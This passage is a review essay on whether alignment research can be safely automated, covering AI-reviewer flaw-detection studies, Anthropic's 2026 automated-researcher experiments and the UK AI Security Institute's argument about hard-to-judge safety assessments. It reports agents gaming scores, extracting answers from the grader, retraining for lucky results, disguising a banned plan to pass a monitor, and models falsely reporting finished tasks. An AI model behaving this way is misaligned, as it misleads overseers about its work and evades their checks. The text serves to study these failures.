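Carlsmith accepted that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he also wanted to explain where it comes from, and he considered experiments and formal methods among the most important sources. His categories are useful for explaining this. The scale has the advantage of fitting cases like Emma's, where a claim is easy to test but it is hard to notice that there is a claim to make.

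Another commenter answered Carlsmith's question about what makes alignment different more directly. The commenter argued that, at the broadest level, companies can measure progress in capabilities by fairly objective results, such as revenue from AI and later the world's production of chips and electricity, but can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be wrong. Capabilities research might therefore simply be easier to automate, and no amount of work on automating alignment would remove this risk. The commenter added that the people least worried about the risk would push ahead fastest, so society would need norms or laws to slow them down. Carlsmith basically agreed.

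*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* contains a similar argument about which feedback is safe to collect. A company can let an AI do research for profit and measure how much money it makes. The AI may turn out to be misaligned, but measuring the profits does not make it dangerous. The equivalent test for alignment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe, and correct the model afterwards.

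This also weakens one of Carlsmith's reasons for comfort, that companies need good evaluation for their own products. One commenter imagined an owner giving an AI $100,000 and promising to press a reward button after withdrawing $1 billion from the same account. The owner would wait a year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants looked for crimes or other tricks. Nobody would have to understand the AI's business plan. If the AI could pursue goals over years, companies could automate much of the economy this way without learning how to judge an untested argument.

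Carlsmith had already written that such long-term rewards are slow and scarce, which makes them hard to train on. The commenter replied that people reached the Moon without having practised on earlier Moon landings. This counts somewhat against the idea that long projects need long training, but only if the AI already generalises as well as people do. Companies also want to catch bad work within a year, so commercial pressure should still produce some progress on evaluation.

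### How often AI reviewers catch planted flaws

Researchers have begun to measure how good AI critics are by damaging sound papers on purpose. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) took 133 papers accepted at AI and language-processing conferences and had a language model write 391 versions with broken reasoning. In some, the model turned a correlation into a causal claim, reversed cause and effect, or removed the conditions attached to a finding. In others, it weakened a result until it no longer supported the conclusion, or added a claim that no experiment in the paper supported. For comparison, they made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as American spelling in place of British.

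Dycke and Gurevych compared reviews of the edited papers with reviews of the originals on three measures: how many comments concerned soundness, how positive the statements were, and the overall score. They did not count how many flaws each reviewer named. No AI reviewer's reviews changed significantly more when the edits broke a paper's reasoning than when they were harmless. As a control, the researchers added a comment about the flaw to existing reviews and lowered the scores, and their method detected the difference on all three measures.

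This result is about averages, so a reviewer could still occasionally notice a flaw. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers from the same collection and counted a flaw as caught if the review listed it as a weakness. Three systems that prompted a large language model caught between 15% and 21% of the flaws. The best system, built on a much smaller model, caught 27%. In some failures, a system identified the error in its working notes but left it out of the review, so it did not meet even the lower standard from the comments, that an AI should at least mention what it knows.

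Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, got much higher rates with newer models and a different mix of errors. They used language models to insert 357 errors into copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, with at most four errors per copy. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were in the mathematics, numbers, citations or general text. Some reviewers got a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others got 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Skepthical, the team's own system, combines several models with tools that run calculations and fetch the cited papers.

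| Reviewer | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |

The instructions often mattered as much as the model. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, scored 29% on the astrophysics papers with the short instructions and 61% with the long ones. It had the same tools both times, but with the short instructions it just read the paper and replied. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats this kind of gap as a failure of elicitation. According to *FLAWS* (2025), Liu and Shah found in 2023 that language models were poor at finding flaws when they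 reviewed a whole paper, but did better when asked specifically for errors.

Access to the evidence was not enough either. Claude Code could have looked up the cited astrophysics papers but never did, and it caught 27% of the citation errors even with the long instructions. Skepthical, which has to read the cited papers, caught 47%.

For most of the systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to undamaged papers were clearly wrong, although objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. False alarms are also more tolerable than missed flaws here, because a reader can investigate an objection but has nothing to investigate when a system overlooks a flaw.

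If GPT-5.5's 81% applied to decisive omissions, a clean verdict in the earlier example would leave a 16% chance that something was missing. With ProReviewer's 27%, that chance would be 42%. There is little reason to think either rate applies. Zubeldia and colleagues planted only objective errors that they could locate in the text. They excluded missing controls and inadequate experiments, which are much closer to what Wentworth was worried about, because these are harder to quantify and generally have no clear right answer.

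Some researchers have deliberately removed material from papers. Dycke and Gurevych mention that Li and colleagues (2025) removed details such as how an experiment was implemented, and looked only at the effect on review scores. Tyser and colleagues (2024) removed parts such as the discussion of related work and checked whether reviewers noticed. These omissions are easier to miss than an incorrect sum, but a reviewer knows that every paper should contain what was removed. Emma had no list of expected contents that would have shown her an assumption about diffusion was missing.

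Tests built on real mistakes avoid some of this artificiality. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used retracted papers, and GPT-4o-mini found around 40% of the errors. Dycke and Gurevych suspect that finding many such errors takes memory more than reasoning, as when a paper misstates a well-known formula. Retractions also include only mistakes that somebody eventually caught.

*Tampered ML* (2026) uses proposals for experiments rather than finished papers, which brings it closer to the decision that AI developers face. It reconstructs a proposal from a real paper, then makes a second version with a known flaw. A test for omissions could use proposals with a decisive gap that researchers discovered only after the model's training data ended. The model would then have to notice a gap that experts at the time had missed but that the people running the test knew about.

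## 2026: automated researchers do well on benchmarks, while harder judgements remain in dispute

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research largely by themselves. Both concern the empirical work that Carlsmith wanted to automate first.

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model that makes mistakes as the teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better.

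They scored each method by the fraction of the performance gap it recovered. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on the true answers. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's answers recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, so it scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents came up with their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their results, although people had given each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction.

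The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test. Results on maths and coding tasks, which played no part in this search, are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter still double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where its half-point gain was within the noise.

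The agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But some methods that exploited quirks of the maths and coding data also did well on the harder problems meant to expose such tricks, presumably because those problems had the same quirks.

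The experiment also provides some direct support for Christiano's 2022 claim that checking is easier than producing, at least where much of the checking can be done with a score. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They do not expect this advantage to last, because agents that optimise only for a score may eventually find methods that people cannot follow.

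### Ten measurable failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes an August experiment on ten problems that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For each method, an agent wrote a short paper before seeing any results, got a monitor's approval for the code, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

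A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the researchers ran Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, the trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

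The human baseline came from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to propose a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison favoured the agents in some ways. They could revise their methods after seeing scores, which the people could not do, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general ability, though a second attempt might have fixed this. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six proposals. The agents'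 best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest using agents to find promising methods and people to refine them. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for the people.

The check on general ability was also fairly weak. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise. The check could rule out a collapse in ability, but not a substantial loss.

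A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent retrained the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. One re-run reached the top three for its problem, but none of the methods the researchers reported involved cheating. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their reasoning, but warns that future models might not do so.

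In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version. This is closer to the situation that developers will face, but Sonnet was optimising the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test.

People chose the measures in both experiments, so neither tests conceptual work. People decided that a small model teaching a larger one was a useful stand-in for humans supervising superintelligence. They also chose the ten failures and read samples from each benchmark to check that it measured the right thing. The agents never had to judge whether better scores would make a real system safe enough to deploy. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which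 leaves agents with nothing to optimise.

### Why reviewers may miss an AI's errors

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which considers what happens when AI takes over those judgements too. They assume that the AI is not scheming, but argue that its research could still convince people that a dangerous system is safe.

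Bowkis and colleagues examine the overall safety assessment, an estimate from all the available evidence of how likely the next AI system is to be safe, which here means not scheming. Researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how much these reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues call the assessment a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it lacks clear criteria for success and that human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

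Training on human approval creates a problem for such tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's papers contain 100 errors and reviewers would catch 80 of them. Training penalises the errors that reviewers catch, so it removes 75 of those 80 but leaves the 20 that reviewers miss. The papers now have only 25 errors, but reviewers catch one in five of them instead of four in five. People who judge the work by how many errors they find will think it has improved more than it has.

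Human researchers also seek approval, but Bowkis and colleagues expect training to push AI systems to seek it much more strongly. They add that AI may make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test know that it is being tested. A reviewer who knew about this could easily fix it, but a model might also recognise a test from clues in the writing that no person would notice.

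As evidence that models already make errors on difficult work, Bowkis and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These figures show that models misreport their work, but they are only indirect evidence about errors that nobody catches, because people already knew these tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues plausibly explain why uncaught errors would accumulate, but they have not measured how many there are.

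Other sciences have recovered from similar errors, but alignment researchers may not get the chance to. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and they gave up the idea because of experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity.

### When sound papers add up to a false conclusion

An assessment can also fail when every paper in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Someone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident.

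An example with made-up numbers shows how large the error can be. If the chance that the system is scheming starts at 50%, the odds that it is safe are 1 to 1. Ten independent papers that each double those odds raise them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The chance of scheming is then 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that after reading the papers, there is still a 20% chance that their shared assumption is false, and that if it is false they show nothing. In that case the chance of scheming goes back to 50%. The overall chance is

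0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%,

which is about a hundred times higher. Ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly change this figure, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the assumption. To get the risk below 1%, researchers would have to reduce the chance that the assumption is false to less than 2%.

Reviewers can allow for a shared assumption that they know about. Safety engineers already draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Bowkis and colleagues think this may help. Dependencies that nobody has noticed are the danger, and AI could add many of them, because copies of one model share their training and so probably many blind spots. Asking an AI to select a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but people would then have to trust its selection.

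Anthropic's experiments provide some evidence that automated researchers tend to produce similar ideas. When Wen and colleagues did not give the agents different starting directions, the agents quickly settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same published technique. This may be sensible if the technique is good, and similar ideas do not always contain the same errors. But agreement among a hundred agents is probably much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent researchers.

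### Can training or AI assistance fix this?

One possible solution, which Carlsmith also considered, is to rely on what AI learns from tasks that people can judge. For example, developers could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better one. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the model may learn the wrong lesson, and people who cannot judge the new test will not know whether the training worked.

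Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, has since left the institute and co-founded Resolution, which researches the alignment of superintelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described a chatbot that DeepMind had trained to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write extremely racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving thought this might be true, but that people rely on it too much. The story shows that such failures can happen, but the chatbot dates from around 2022, so the story doesn't show how often they happen now.

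Scalable oversight is the other main option. Bowkis and colleagues have two doubts about using it on a safety assessment. The first is that if developers split the assessment into smaller questions, some will still be hard to judge, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. The second is that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers, which are probabilities that depend on each other rather than parts of a deductive argument, as in a standard debate.

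Irving also described an older problem, which researchers at OpenAI found in experiments where people debated physics questions in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the flaw was. When the honest debater said there must be a mistake somewhere, the dishonest one could demand to know where. Irving thinks any method of scalable oversight could run into this problem, and says no current method has been proved to work for superintelligence, even in a simplified mathematical setting.

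Bowkis and colleagues propose several tests. Besides some that resemble Carlsmith's, they suggest having AI systems take over real research projects that finished after the systems' training data ended. Other tests address the combining of evidence more directly:

- Researchers could ask AI systems to forecast groups of related events and check whether they allow for the connections between them.
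- One team could get an AI to hide errors in a whole collection of papers, while another team uses AI to look for them. This would show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review.
- An AI could replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies designed to capture what the collection established. Researchers would score these by how well another AI could predict the original conclusions from them.

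The last proposal would give people much less to read. But if the original papers shared a false assumption, the new studies could get a perfect score by reproducing it.

### What a proof checker leaves open

Irving hopes to avoid some of these difficulties by doing more of the work in mathematics. He thinks theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because an AI can try to prove a result and get a clear signal of whether it succeeded. Resolution plans to rely heavily on this.

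A proof checker cannot confirm that a formal statement captures what people wanted to know, as in Carlsmith's example of theorems about "agents". Suppose researchers want to prove that an overseer will catch any AI that lies, and they define lying as stating something the AI represents internally as false. This definition excludes misleading people with carefully chosen truths, so the overseer could miss that kind of deception even if the proof is flawless.

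A theorem can also be true only because no possible system satisfies all of its assumptions. Any conclusion then follows from them, and the checker will accept the proof. Researchers can guard against this by asking for an example of a system that satisfies the assumptions, and they can often check the example formally too. They have no similar test for whether their definition of lying is correct.

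Formal methods still save people a lot of work, since they may only have to read a page of definitions instead of hundreds of pages of proof. This approach is safest when people write the statement first and the AI supplies only the proof. If the AI also chooses the definitions and is rewarded for finding proofs, training will favour definitions that make the theorem easy to prove. Irving wants to show in simplified settings which training methods fail and which work, and then persuade AI companies to try the better ones, which is a more modest aim than proving that a real system is safe.

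### Where the disagreement stands

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the April study, remains optimistic about automating alignment research. Jacob Pfau, another author of the AI Security Institute paper, raised the worry about shared errors with him, arguing that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by copies of one model would lose this protection. Pfau also thought that small judgement calls occur throughout all research, even in apparently clear-cut tasks like writing code, so people could not isolate and check each one.

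Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern. He expects a period in which AI does more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, and he thinks people can use what they learn then to instruct the models to avoid shared errors. He thinks most of the small judgement calls do not matter much. But he called getting better work out of models on fuzzy tasks one of the biggest weak points of the plan, and said researchers had not made much progress on it.

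His answer works for errors that people eventually notice. It is less convincing for the errors that Bowkis and colleagues worry about most, which human reviewers miss because they share the same blind spot or because training has selected for errors they overlook. On superhuman research, Leike replies that developers only need to reach human level, using data they can collect from human researchers, and can leave the next step to the automated researcher. Someone would still have to judge whether it got that step right.

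Cotton-Barratt, writing in November 2026, expects AI companies to automate most empirical alignment research anyway, because it takes nearly the same skills as making AI more capable. He therefore sees little need to speed up this automation, and more value in working out what the automated researchers should measure. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar view from their own results. They expect the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

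Cotton-Barratt would also like to automate conceptual work, though he thinks this carries some risk. He suggests, among other things, building benchmarks for it that AI researchers could aim at. People would first have to decide which answers deserve high marks. The agents in the April experiment found ways to cheat on a test with objectively correct answers, and a test of conceptual judgement would probably be easier to game.

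Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic. In a debate with Irving on scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026, he said that aligning superintelligence is more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions, or of anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. But in the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that although the companies' mixture of methods could work, nobody has a strong argument that it will, and that the right time to slow AI development had already passed.

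Paul Christiano, whose 2022 claim about verification started much of this dispute, has become publicly active again. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope, in Patel's summary, is that AI systems will find the solution themselves while AI progress is accelerating, when people would have the least time to check it.
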